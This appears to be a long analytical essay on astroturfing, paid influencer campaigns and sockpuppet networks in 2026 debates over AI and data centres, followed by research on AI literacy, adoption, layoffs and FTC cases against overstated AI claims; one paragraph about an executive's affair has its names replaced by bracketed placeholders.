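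The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks and requires at least 60% of their output during that time to concern AI's effects on society. Content about job losses counts towards this quota, as does content about extinction, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, mainly discusses AI's effects on work. The event where Drew Spartz described putting "murder" in a video title marked the end of one such fellowship. The dozen or so participants included former climate activists and a creator who used to post about books.

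A funder has less control when it sets a quota for a subject than when it supplies a script. A fellow could use the 60% to argue that fears of AI are exaggerated. But the organisers choose the fellows and the speakers, and creators who hope for further support have a reason not to disappoint them. The funders publicise both programmes, but someone who watches a single video would learn of the support only if the creator mentioned it. It is unclear how consistently grantees do so.

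FLI also runs a much larger advertising campaign called Protect What's Human. Huxiu reports that it began in February 2026 with a budget of up to $8 million and concentrated on Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The two main advertisements show children cycling, farmers, carpenters and young parents, and end with the message that human intelligence is the most important kind. They show almost no technology and include no claims about what it can do. While promoting the campaign, however, FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, forecast that AI would replace people first at work and then as companions, therapists and lovers, and said regulators had only a year or two to act.

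FLI announced the campaign under its own name, but its recruitment of creators was closer to the industry's methods. According to Huxiu, a public relations firm called People First sought builders, teachers, musicians, veterans and hard-working families, with followings of any size. They would work from a common framework and be paid 10 to 15 working days after posting. It is unclear whether the resulting posts were labelled as paid. Under the test of concealment, a sincere post by a teacher who already held the view would be advertising if it disclosed the payment and astroturfing if it did not.

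Huxiu's essay is a polemic, and it sometimes makes routine publicity sound like a conspiracy. For example, it quotes a job advertisement in which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, sought someone to "build the amplifier network" of creators and video editors who would spread its material. An organisation hiding its influence would be unlikely to post this online. Still, the advertisement shows that safety groups plan how to spread their message, as companies do.

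The New York Times has also found paid posts in favour of regulation. Bensinger and Thompson (2026), in *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content*, identified more than 100 creators whom a progressive group had paid up to $30 a post to make videos about the cost of living. One creator posed as a young man struggling with grocery bills near Dallas, in videos that included one with almost three million views. In June he admitted that he did not live in Texas and that someone had paid for all of it. Bensinger and Thompson list a campaign for tighter AI regulation, which is a policy demand rather than a capability claim, among similar efforts that paid ordinary people this year. The $30 rate and the false Texas identity come from the cost-of-living campaign, so they do not show what the AI campaign paid or whether its creators lied about themselves.

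### The offer to Sabine Hossenfelder

In a YouTube video on September 5, 2026, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said she had turned down an offer to make a video about the dangers of AI. People who have summarized her account disagree about what the offer involved.

Huxiu reports that a lobbying organisation, which would not name its funder, offered a large sum and a finished script. The script specified which papers to cite, which warnings to repeat and how frightened to look, and left little room for changes. *Everybody Who Isn’t “Viewers Like You”* (4gravitons, 2026), a post on a physics blog, attributes the offer instead to effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI. It compares their approach to the grants educators often receive to cover a particular subject, and does not mention a script.

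The difference matters because a grant to explain a subject lets the creator reach their own conclusion, while a fixed script does not. Huxiu does not quote Hossenfelder directly for its most striking details, and it acknowledges that the rejected deal left no further payments to trace. The evidence that she was offered a script is therefore weak. Even a direct quotation would give only one side's description of a private negotiation, and only the original messages could show exactly what the organisation asked for. Because Hossenfelder refused the deal, there was no sponsored video to disclose.

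4gravitons defends such grants by distinguishing creators who teach from creators who judge. People expect *Sesame Street* to teach established material such as the alphabet, so it does little harm if a foundation pays its makers to do that. Hossenfelder's followers want her own verdict on contested ideas, which a grant from someone with a favoured answer would undermine. The blog adds that YouTube viewers cannot always tell which kind of creator they are watching.

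The comparison with American public television works less well for AI risk than for the alphabet, because experts disagree about how large the risk is. A creator who teaches one side's case as settled is making a judgement, whatever the channel's usual style. Public television also lists its funders on screen, so the example supports the case for visibly credited grants better than the case for grants in general.

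### Paid product endorsements

The largest reported payments to individual creators were for ordinary product marketing. Shibu (2026), in *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000*, summarises reporting by CNBC, whose sources said the two companies were paying some creators $400,000 to $600,000 each to promote AI tools over several months. $600,000 would buy 120 videos at Build American AI's rate. Other AI brands were paying up to $100,000 for one post, and some creators received travel or early access to products.

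These deals fall under the FTC's rules, so creators should disclose them, and a viewer who sees the label knows that the company wants to sell something. A clearly disclosed deal is not astroturfing. Sponsored creators make much more direct claims about AI capability than the political campaigns do. A typical sponsored video shows a creator using a coding assistant to fix a program or a chatbot to speed up research, which makes the tool's usefulness look concrete.

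A sponsored video of an AI tool is a demonstration, so it does not show how often the tool succeeds. The sponsorship label discloses the payment but not any failed attempts. The video would be more informative if the creator chose the task without the company's help and reported every attempt, but the company would then have less reason to pay for it.

Creators who refuse AI sponsorships also affect what audiences see. Jack Lepiarz, who has more than seven million followers, turned down $20,000 to promote AI image generators and told CNBC he would have refused a larger sum. He objected that the technology would make it harder for ordinary people to earn a living, not that it failed to work. If many creators with such objections refuse these deals, sponsored demonstrations will come mostly from people who are comfortable with AI, and their audiences will hear less about its downsides even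 when every post is clearly labeled.

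## Fake accounts, and whether covert promotion changes opinion

Followers can ask a paid creator who is paying, but the person named on a sockpuppet account doesn't exist. In 2026, investigators described several groups of fake accounts that posted about AI policy. One group defended the chipmaker Nvidia, while others, linked to China, criticised American data centres. Investigators can often show that such accounts are fake, but have much more trouble showing who paid for them or whether they changed anyone's mind.

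### A network that took Nvidia's side

Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (November 10, 2026) describes more than 400 apparent sockpuppets that had posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit since November 2025, generally taking Nvidia's side. They wrote mainly about export controls, the rules that limit which AI chips US companies can sell to China. They also played down chip smuggling, attacked Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and dismissed concerns about AI and calls to slow its development.

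The accounts posed as ordinary people, including day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. They most often targeted Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who argues for tighter export controls. Dozens of the accounts sent him more than 100 replies in a year. They also insulted members of Congress from both parties. One account called a congresswoman's post "simply a lie" three times in eight minutes.

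In early November, [newspaper] reported that US intelligence believed [executive] had had an affair with a Chinese spy. Dozens of the accounts dismissed the story because they said it relied on anonymous sources and too little evidence. *[Source A]* reports that [executive] admitted the affair that weekend, although the admission does not establish that the woman was a spy. [Executive] left his post that month but was back by December 4, according to *[Source B]*.

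Almost none of this concerned what AI systems can do. Posts that dismissed concerns about AI came closest, but someone who calls the danger exaggerated may think either that AI is weak or that its makers have it under control.

### What each sign of coordination can prove

To attribute a network fully, an investigator has to show that the accounts are fake and that the same people run them, and also identify those people and their funders. Strong evidence on one point may not help establish the next.

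Similar wording is evidence of coordination. Six accounts defending Huang wrote in nearly the same words that he had made clear in May that Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips were not going to China. Six strangers would rarely do this by chance. But real supporters also copy each other and repeat lines from interviews, so the wording is more convincing alongside the other signs than by itself, and it does not identify the operator.

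The hidden locations are evidence that the accounts misrepresent themselves. X lists about 80% of them as based in the United States, but for nearly all of those it warns that the location may not be accurate. This suggests that they connect through a VPN or proxy, which hides a user's location. Many honest people use VPNs, so the warning is weak evidence about a single account but much stronger evidence about a large group. Even if half of all ordinary users received the warning, ten users chosen at random would all have it only about one time in a thousand, and this group has about 300 accounts. This reasoning would fail if the investigators had used the warning to find the accounts. The warning also does not show where the operators are.

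The best evidence that someone hired the network is that the same accounts also support the Rapid Support Forces, a side in Sudan's civil war that the United States has accused of genocide. An Nvidia enthusiast would have no obvious reason to support them too. Model Republic concludes that the accounts have promoted messages for various clients over several years, and traces them to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. Because an operator with many clients could be posting for any of them, identifying it is only weak evidence of who ordered a particular post.

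Some posts may have had no client. Jones's *Nobody Talks Like This* describes 50 AI-powered accounts that spread propaganda about Sudan and are not known to belong to the same network. Most of their posts were filler meant to make the accounts look human, and many were about AI hype, sport and marketing. A fake account may therefore praise AI only as filler. Filler is a less plausible explanation for a hundred replies to one specialist on export controls.

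The evidence of who was behind a network is stronger in the case of Stoic, a marketing firm in Tel Aviv. In 2024 Meta and OpenAI, which could see data from inside their own services, both linked the firm to a network that posted Islamophobic content aimed at Canadians, according to *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) by DFRLab, a research group that studies online manipulation. Meta removed more than 500 Facebook accounts. The New York Times, Haaretz and the monitoring group FakeReporter reported that an Israeli ministry had paid for the work. DFRLab later found another network that behaved similarly, but *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (2024) describes any link between the two as unknown.

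Outside investigators can sometimes learn more by studying an operator's websites and servers. Citizen Lab's *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) examined the digital infrastructure of another Israeli company and found that it had trained government employees in Angola. The training included launching a supervised influence operation, so in this case the researchers connected the operator to a customer.

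An Nvidia spokesperson told the Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, that the company had recently become aware of the accounts and had tried and failed to identify their source. That could well be true. A shareholder, a chip reseller or a government that wants the chips also had a reason to pay, and a contractor could have hired the network without telling Nvidia. The accounts' similar wording and hidden locations fit all of these explanations.

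### The China-linked accounts

OpenAI had a different kind of evidence because it could read the operators' prompts. In June 2026 the company reported banning two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls the first cluster "Data Center Bandwagon". The cluster's users wrote prompts in Chinese asking for short English comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. The comments argued that data centres and AI were raising electricity costs for ordinary households.

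The users also asked for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auctions, which pay power suppliers to be available at peak demand. They based these on an article in a legitimate regional newspaper. Fake accounts then posted the strips on X beside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thinks the users worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The users had ChatGPT polish their internal work reports, one of which explained how to build trustworthy personas on Facebook and keep backup accounts.

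OpenAI named the second cluster "Tech and Tariffs". Its users requested comments and cartoons accusing the United States of seeking technological dominance, and specified that the cartoons show President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI could not determine which institution the users belonged to.

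Another set of X accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI's models had not written these posts. The company linked the accounts to "Tech and Tariffs" because accounts from both sets amplified each other and once quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. Those accounts all dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. Like the evidence Model Republic used, this evidence is behavioural, so it is less certain than a match between a prompt and a published post.

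The campaigns reached very few people. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement, and the company placed the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads. OpenAI needs data centres and was a target of the campaigns, so it had an interest in presenting the threat as serious. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the report echoed recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry. Five days earlier, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), groups that promote AI had blamed China and its proxies for a barrage of messages they believed came from bots. OpenAI's finding that the campaigns had little effect is more credible because it did not help the case that the threat was serious.

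In late August X said it had identified 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese operation. About 200 of them had posted about AI and energy policy in a way that X said could manipulate the debate. These posts were about strain on the grid and rising utility bills, and some included cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense. Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, gives no figure for how many people saw them. The headline presents the operation's effect on opinion as a fact, but Walker writes that domestic opposition "is very real". Walker also notes that X's owner, Elon Musk, depends on data centres for his AI businesses.

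These campaigns were deceptive because a company worker in China posed as an American parent or clerk, but many of the posts linked to accurate news. Their claims about electricity prices were not claims about AI capability, and a reader who believed them after following the links would not necessarily have been misinformed.

### The dispute over Alethea's analysis

*All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), published in July by the security company Alethea, is the most detailed account of foreign interest in American data centres. It covers January to June and describes three layers of activity: state media, covert operations and mass-produced AI content. It counts roughly 700 mentions in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media, or about four a day across the three countries. Outlets such as RT and China Daily published these under their own names, so they were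 propaganda but not astroturfing.

The covert operations did publish fabrications, but the clearest examples concerned Armenia. Storm-1516, a Russian operation, targeted a data centre in the town of Hrazdan. One false story, on a copy of the technology site TechCrunch, predicted a magnitude-7.4 earthquake within 35 days. Another, published under a real journalist's name on a copy of Gizmodo, claimed the local power supply could not support the facility.

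Much of the mass-produced material may have been commercial. Alethea cites Facebook groups with names like "Life in Oklahoma" that people in Bangladesh ran anonymously. 404 Media found hundreds of similar pages posting AI-generated images against data centres, tailored to each state, such as farmland with a defiant message mowed into it. It called the pages' owners "grifters" and suggested treating such spam as a sign of what already worries Americans. If the owners choose subjects that attract clicks, the images result from public opposition, even if they later add to it.

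Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, accepts that the posts and accounts are real but disputes Alethea's interpretation of them. In Richards's assessment, nearly all the examples translated, reposted or reframed the work of American journalists and researchers. They included thermal footage first broadcast by PBS and concerns about household bills that Reuters, Brookings and the New York Times had published. The audience was often not American. Richards argues that grouping credible journalism with invented stories makes the journalism look suspect.

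Alethea did not dispute this description. It told Richards that foreign actors often don't fabricate falsehoods, probably because they have realised they don't need to. When asked about influence, it said, "The analysis does not attempt to measure impact. To suggest so would be dishonest." Alethea also wrote in its analysis that foreign actors "did not create this grievance".

Yet Alethea also described data centres as the first industry where the foreign influence "playbook has fully played out", and warned of stalled permits and radicalised opposition. It says the playbook is to "find a raw nerve", post large amounts of content that echoes what people already say, and let the division widen. Its analysis has evidence for the first two steps but not for the last, which is a claim about effects. Alethea also sells monitoring to companies that might worry about such campaigns.

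The covert posts can do harm despite Richards's criticism, because an account posing as an American can mislead people about how many Americans share a concern, even when the article it shares is true. The harm depends on whether people see the post and how it affects them.

### Posts made, posts seen and minds changed

Reports on fake accounts usually count posts, because posts are easy to collect, but a campaign can produce many posts and draw little authentic engagement. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes a Russian operation, unrelated to AI, in which more than 1,000 accounts produced an estimated 150,000 quote-posts in three waves over three days. By October 10, X's suspensions had cut the number of quote-posts still visible to about 38,000. The original posts drew little authentic engagement.

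Engagement is a poor measure of persuasion too. Jones found that many of the people who responded to the Sudan accounts did so to accuse them of being bots. The Breakout Scale measures how far an operation spreads, not how many people it convinces.

The best evidence on whether covert posts reach people and change their opinions comes from Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked repeated surveys of about 1,500 Americans to the posts in their Twitter feeds. Exposure to the Russian accounts was concentrated among strong Republicans, and 1% of users accounted for 70% of it. Respondents' feeds contained far more posts from news outlets and politicians than from the Russian accounts. The study found no meaningful relationship between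 exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes and behaviors of American Twitter users in late 2017*. They followed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats for a month and found that interacting with the Russian accounts had no substantial effect on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. The people who interacted with the accounts most were already strongly partisan, so there was little room to change their minds. Neither study was an experiment, and neither could rule out small effects.

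Hidden promotion does affect opinion in experiments, where everyone has to read the material. In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) tested pro-Russian comments of the kind that sockpuppets post, on three political issues, in an experiment with 2,353 participants. The comments shifted readers' opinions and made them less certain. The researchers also tried three ways of preparing people in advance. Only rebutting the specific arguments they were about to read helped, and that protection was short-lived.

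Front groups can have a similar effect. In *Astroturfing Global Warming* (2011), Cho, Martens and colleagues asked participants to use the websites of either real grassroots groups or fake ones that served business interests. Those who used the fake groups' sites became less certain about what causes global warming and about the human role in it, and such doubt may be enough to help a company that faces regulation.

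The laboratory and field results are compatible, because posts can persuade their readers without measurably changing national opinion. If 1% of adults saw a campaign's posts and one in 20 of them changed their mind, national opinion would move by only 0.05 percentage points, far too little for an ordinary poll to detect. A campaign could still matter if it reached the few people who decide a question. Many of the Nvidia network's replies went to legislators and policy specialists, which suggests that its operators may have wanted to give them a false impression of public opinion. Nobody seems to have measured whether this worked.

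### What happens when people learn who paid

Exposing the sponsor of a covert campaign can undo much of the campaign's benefit. *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) tested messages from front groups, whose names disguised the companies behind them. At first the messages moved opinion in the sponsors' favour and improved people's view of the front groups. When the researchers revealed the deception, those gains faded and people thought less of the sponsors.

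This result is stronger than the one for AI labels described earlier, perhaps because readers who learn of a hidden sponsor realize that an interested party tried to fool them.

Exposing covert promotion can also harm groups that did nothing wrong. In *Poisoning the Well* (2023), Walker and Le found in survey experiments that when people learned an apparently local advocacy group had a hidden sponsor, they lost trust in advocacy groups in general as well as in that group. A person who reads about the Nvidia network may therefore become more suspicious of a real nurse's aide who favours chip exports.

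This gives investigators a reason to specify which accounts were fake. It also gives dishonest people a reason to accuse their opponents, since a false accusation might damage trust in the same way as a true one. Suspicion did similar damage in the earlier planted-voices example, where a manager discounted honest colleagues.

None of these experiments tested claims about AI capability. A study that did could show people identical posts claiming that an AI system can or cannot do a certain job, vary whether the posts appear to come from one person or 20, and tell some participants that a company wrote them all. Asking participants a month later which tasks the system can do would show how much of the effect lasted.

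### Did fake accounts turn Americans against data centres?

Public opposition rose during these campaigns. Walker cites University of Pennsylvania surveys in which the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in early August. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that voters rejected the industry's position in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November.

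A rise of 12 points is large, but the measured level of opposition depends heavily on the question. Roth (2026), in *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*, cites a Gallup poll from March in which 71% said they would oppose a data centre where they live, including 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. Only 53% said the same of a nuclear power plant. Gallup's 71% is 22 points higher than Pennsylvania's 49% from about the same time. Someone who compared Pennsylvania's figure with a later poll by another organisation could therefore find a rise or fall that never happened. The 12-point rise is better evidence because both figures come from the same university's surveys.

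The campaigns OpenAI found probably came too early to have caused the rise, unless their effect was delayed. Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026) dates them to late 2025 and early 2026, so they had begun before the first Pennsylvania survey, and much of the activity may have been over by then. Most of the rise came after that survey. The state media activity that Alethea tracked lasted until June, so timing alone does not rule it out as a cause.

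The scale is a bigger problem for the theory. The United States has about 270 million adults, and 12% of them is about 32 million people. If the 200 accounts that X identified had caused the whole rise, each would have had to turn about 160,000 people against data centres. A few small accounts can have a large effect if a celebrity or a news outlet picks up their message, but OpenAI found no sign of this in the data-centre campaign.

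There are also more obvious plausible causes. Over the same months, Americans saw news coverage of electricity prices and heard about projects near their homes. In Utah, hundreds of people gathered in Box Elder County to protest against the Stratos Project, a planned 40,000-acre data centre, which they said had gone ahead without adequate public consultation. The polls do not show how much each cause contributed.

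Researchers could test the foreign influence theory by asking respondents whether they use X. If opposition rose as much among people who don't use it, posts there cannot have been the main direct cause. Researchers could also compare areas where electricity bills rose sharply with areas where they did not, and interview the same people before and after a project is announced nearby. Until someone runs these tests, the evidence suggests that foreign accounts joined a movement that was already growing without them and contributed little to it.

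### Kevin O'Leary's claim about protesters

People who want data centres built can use the idea of foreign influence to dismiss objections as deception. After the protests in Utah, Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian television personality and the lead investor in the Stratos Project, claimed on social media and Fox News to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were "proxies for the Chinese government". He later said he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation lawsuit over the statements, according to Richards.

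OpenAI's report showed that some accounts in China posed as Americans online. O'Leary's claim was about identifiable people in Utah, so the report would not have supported it even if it had come out before he made it. He would have needed to show that those people had taken money or instructions from China.

On June 4, the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on alleged Chinese, Russian and Iranian propaganda against American AI development. Its letter also cited an estimate that opposition campaigns had delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of data-centre projects in Virginia alone. That figure measures the effect of the opposition campaigns, and readers could easily mistake it for the effect of foreign propaganda. Legislators have a good reason to ask about foreign operations, but Roth is right to worry that the answers could discredit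 valid criticism.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Trump adviser David Sacks has called the network of organisations that warn about AI the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase implies that the alarm depends on money from a few donors rather than on widespread concern or good evidence.

Critics of the AI industry are now well funded. According to Gage's figures, super PACs concerned with AI safety or with populist opposition to AI companies spent $44.4 million on the 2026 elections through November 6, compared with $27.9 million from those on the industry's side. In October, Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) had already described the safety groups as a major funding force. The industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future, had reported no new donations in the previous quarter.

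Funding does not show that people are insincere or that a forecast is wrong. Super PACs are a poor example of hidden influence, since their donors are public. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit linked to Sacks, campaigns on the other side.

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes a similar argument, comparing AI safety researchers to the people who worked against online disinformation. It criticises the testing organisation METR for its chief executive's political opinions and for working with the RAND Corporation, which receives more than half of its funding from the US government. These points might be relevant to whether METR should have official powers over AI companies, but they don't affect whether a model can finish a 16-hour programming task, which other people can check by running the tests.

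### The September 2026 backlash

The accusations multiplied after September 8, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a thread of warnings about AI. The thread, which he posted under his own name, had 173 million views by September 25, far more attention than anyone has reported for the fake accounts. However, that count may include repeat views by the same people, and the thread did not necessarily persuade those who saw it.

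A wave of posts soon accused people who warn about AI of being doomers, being woke, or belonging to a paid influence campaign. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that promoted these attacks. He sorted the posts into nine themes, including the claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Posts on every theme spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation.

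Johnston concludes that much of the backlash came from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the AI industry, the White House and political organisations such as Leading the Future. He thinks the charge of running a messaging campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He acknowledges that many safety groups are well funded. He also found heavy posting from critics with no known industry ties, and from some people on the left who regard safety fears as industry hype.

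The analysis is good evidence that people with an interest in the outcome helped spread the attacks, but weaker evidence that anyone coordinated them. A resignation that dominates the news will cause a spike in replies even if nobody plans it, and people with similar politics often choose the same arguments. Johnston also suspects that critics planted some tabloid articles, but offers their appearance as the reason. Many of the accounts belonged to known investors, officials and advocacy groups. Because readers could see who was speaking, these posts were lobbying rather than astroturfing, which requires concealment. That reasoning does not cover the influencer posts described earlier, which were mostly unlabelled.

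Johnston's sample also has no comparison group. He works for the Midas Project, which campaigns on one side of this dispute, and he searched for posts on the other. The same search for posts supporting Coxon would probably find many employees and grantees of safety organisations, along with people who have no connection to them. Someone could run both searches with the same rules, record each account's known funding, and have people check for copied wording without knowing which side the posts support. If one side showed much more hidden funding or copying than the other, that would be better evidence for the accusation against it than the timing of a spike.

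## What misperceptions do to adoption and policy

Researchers have found mixed evidence for parts of the intuitive view that people who underestimate AI will avoid it and that voters who misunderstand it will support the wrong laws. People who know little about AI, for example, tend to rate it as less capable than better-informed people do, yet they are often more willing to use it.

### AI literacy and willingness to use AI

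In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) use "AI literacy" to mean objective knowledge about AI and "receptivity" to mean willingness to use it. In four polls, 64% to 74% of respondents predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at better-informed customers.

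In the first of their seven studies, Tully and colleagues compared 27 countries. They measured willingness by the average share of people who agreed with four statements, such as that products using AI make life easier. They measured literacy with an index of AI jobs, courses and programming activity. Agreement was about six percentage points lower in a country with twice another's index score, or about four points lower after adjustment for income, education and life expectancy. But the index mostly reflects how many specialists a country has, so it is weak evidence about ordinary people.

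The other six studies gave individuals multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions about AI. The table compares average scorers with people who scored one standard deviation higher, which means two to five more correct answers. The differences are calculated from the published slopes.

| Participants | Measure of willingness | Scale | Difference for higher scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Would use a chatbot for writing assignments | 1 to 5 | −0.2 |
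| 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | 1 to 5 | −0.2 |
| 1,006 US adults | Prefer AI to a human for five tasks | 1 to 7 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 online participants | General openness to AI products | 1 to 7 | −0.1 |
| 1,099 online workers | Prefer AI to a human for 26 tasks | 1 to 7 | −0.2 |
| 1,006 consumers, in two groups | Prefer AI for tasks that seem to need human traits | 1 to 7 | −0.4 |
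| | Prefer AI for tasks that do not | 1 to 7 | +0.2 |

Tully and colleagues attribute the link to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a program can judge whether a joke is funny may feel awe when it does, and want to use it, while knowing that the program matches patterns lessens the awe. In two of the studies, low scorers agreed more with statements such as AI "seems like wizardry", and that agreement statistically accounted for part of their greater willingness to use AI. The last study also fits the theory, since low scorers were keener on using AI to write an opinionated editorial, and high scorers on using it to check a news outlet's facts.

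Beliefs about capability do not explain why less informed people are more willing to use AI. In the study of general openness, low scorers rated AI as less capable and feared it more. Adjusting for both beliefs strengthened the link between low literacy and willingness, as one would expect if doubts and fears were making low scorers less willing. Believing that AI is capable may well encourage people to use it, but something else makes less informed people keener.

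Careless answers could produce some of this pattern. Participants who skim the questions score badly on the test and scatter their other answers across the scale. Most of the online workers had never used most of the five tools, so scattered answers would look like unusually heavy use. Tully and colleagues used attention checks, and the average score in that study was 12.5 out of 17, so few people can have guessed on every question. But 42% of the undergraduates failed a check, and failing was related to their literacy scores, though excluding them did not change the conclusion.

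### Later tests and contrary results

Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the online workers' data. The overall link held up, but it came mainly from four less familiar kinds of tool: image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps. The predicted chance of never having used such a tool is 50% for people two standard deviations below average in literacy and 82% for people two standard deviations above it. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it rises only from 27% to 35%.

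The result for writing assistants also depends on the analysis. It could easily be due to chance under Inouzhe Valdes's adjustments, which include age and income, but not under the original paper's. Inouzhe Valdes concludes that less informed people had tried more kinds of AI product, not that they were keener on AI in general. Careless answering would also show up most strongly in the four less familiar tools, because for each tool, 65% to 78% of participants had never used it.

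*A double-edged impact of AI literacy* (Na, Liu and Yan, 2026) found the opposite link in a survey of 441 consumers. People with higher AI literacy were more willing to use both medical AI and chatbots for conversation and companionship. For chatbots, this was mainly because they saw more social benefit in AI, which outweighed their greater awareness of its risks.

The two papers define literacy differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Na and colleagues include the ability to apply AI as well as to understand it, while Tully and colleagues tested only knowledge. Regular users tend to be better at applying AI, so Na and colleagues' definition itself creates some positive link between literacy and willingness to use AI.

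Different kinds of knowledge may also affect acceptance of AI differently. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) found that people who understood AI ethics better were less accepting of AI for both personal and professional purposes. Doctors presumably care more about whether a diagnostic tool works than whether it seems magical. *Medical AI Use Intention Among Medical Students and Faculty* found that, in those two groups, expected benefits predicted the intention to use AI better than anything else measured, including literacy.

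None of this research shows what would happen if people learned more about AI. Tully and colleagues measured literacy without trying to change it, and warn that efforts to demystify AI could reduce its appeal. To test this, a researcher could teach a randomly chosen group how language models work and then track their AI use for several months.

### Hiring, firing and waiting

Companies have more reason than consumers to check whether a tool works, but many decide whether to use it before they have evidence. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

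Firms that don't use AI may be right not to. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) found that the most common reason for not using it was that it did not apply to the business. That answer depends partly on what a firm believes AI can do. A roofing company may give it because AI can't lay tiles, without realizing that AI can draft estimates. The best evidence that such beliefs delay adoption is the German experiment described earlier, in which some firms that learned about documented productivity gains were more likely to use AI a year later.

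People can lose their jobs when employers overestimate AI. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential, Not Its Performance*, surveyed about 1,000 executives in December 2025. Some 60% said their organisations had already cut staff in anticipation of AI, and 21% had made large cuts for that reason. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put in place. Executives may also blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, because that sounds better to investors than admitting that sales are falling.

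Expecting an AI system to improve is not a misperception, and may prove right given recent progress, but a company runs into trouble when it cuts staff before the system can do their work. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union said calls were rising and managers had been answering phones. In August the bank admitted that the jobs were not redundant, apologised and reversed the cuts.

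The bank discovered its mistake within weeks because customers kept calling. A firm that underestimates AI may notice only when a competitor becomes cheaper. The cost of that mistake is therefore harder to document, but not necessarily smaller.

### The "robot lawyer"

Some companies sell products on claims they have never tested. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission announced a case against DoNotPay, a subscription service that called itself "the world's first robot lawyer" and charged $36 every two months. DoNotPay said customers could use it to sue for assault without a lawyer and generate "perfectly valid legal documents". It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address.

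According to the complaint, DoNotPay had not tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer or hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. US advertising law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC therefore needed to prove only that DoNotPay lacked evidence that its own software could do a lawyer's work, not that software can't do that work. This standard suits a technology that changes quickly, because a company with a better system can make the same claim once it has tested that system.

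DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations. It agreed to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming without evidence that its service could replace a professional. The FTC finalized the order in February 2025. The payment equals the price of about 5,400 two-month subscriptions and is unlikely to deter a larger company.

In a later case, the FTC alleged in April 2025 that the company Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC cited independent testing that found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose text, slightly better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

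These rules protect buyers only against exaggeration by sellers. A columnist who tells readers that a useful tool doesn't work may also cost them money, but the rules don't apply because the columnist isn't advertising anything. The rules also don't cover most forecasts or the political messages discussed earlier.

### Nuclear power and genetically modified food

Researchers have measured what opponents knew in earlier debates about technology. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019), Fernbach, Light and colleagues asked a representative sample of US adults how strongly they opposed such foods and how well they understood them, then tested their knowledge of science and genetics. People who were more strongly opposed tended to score lower on the test but rate their own understanding higher. The researchers found similar results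 in France and Germany, and for gene therapy, but not for climate change.

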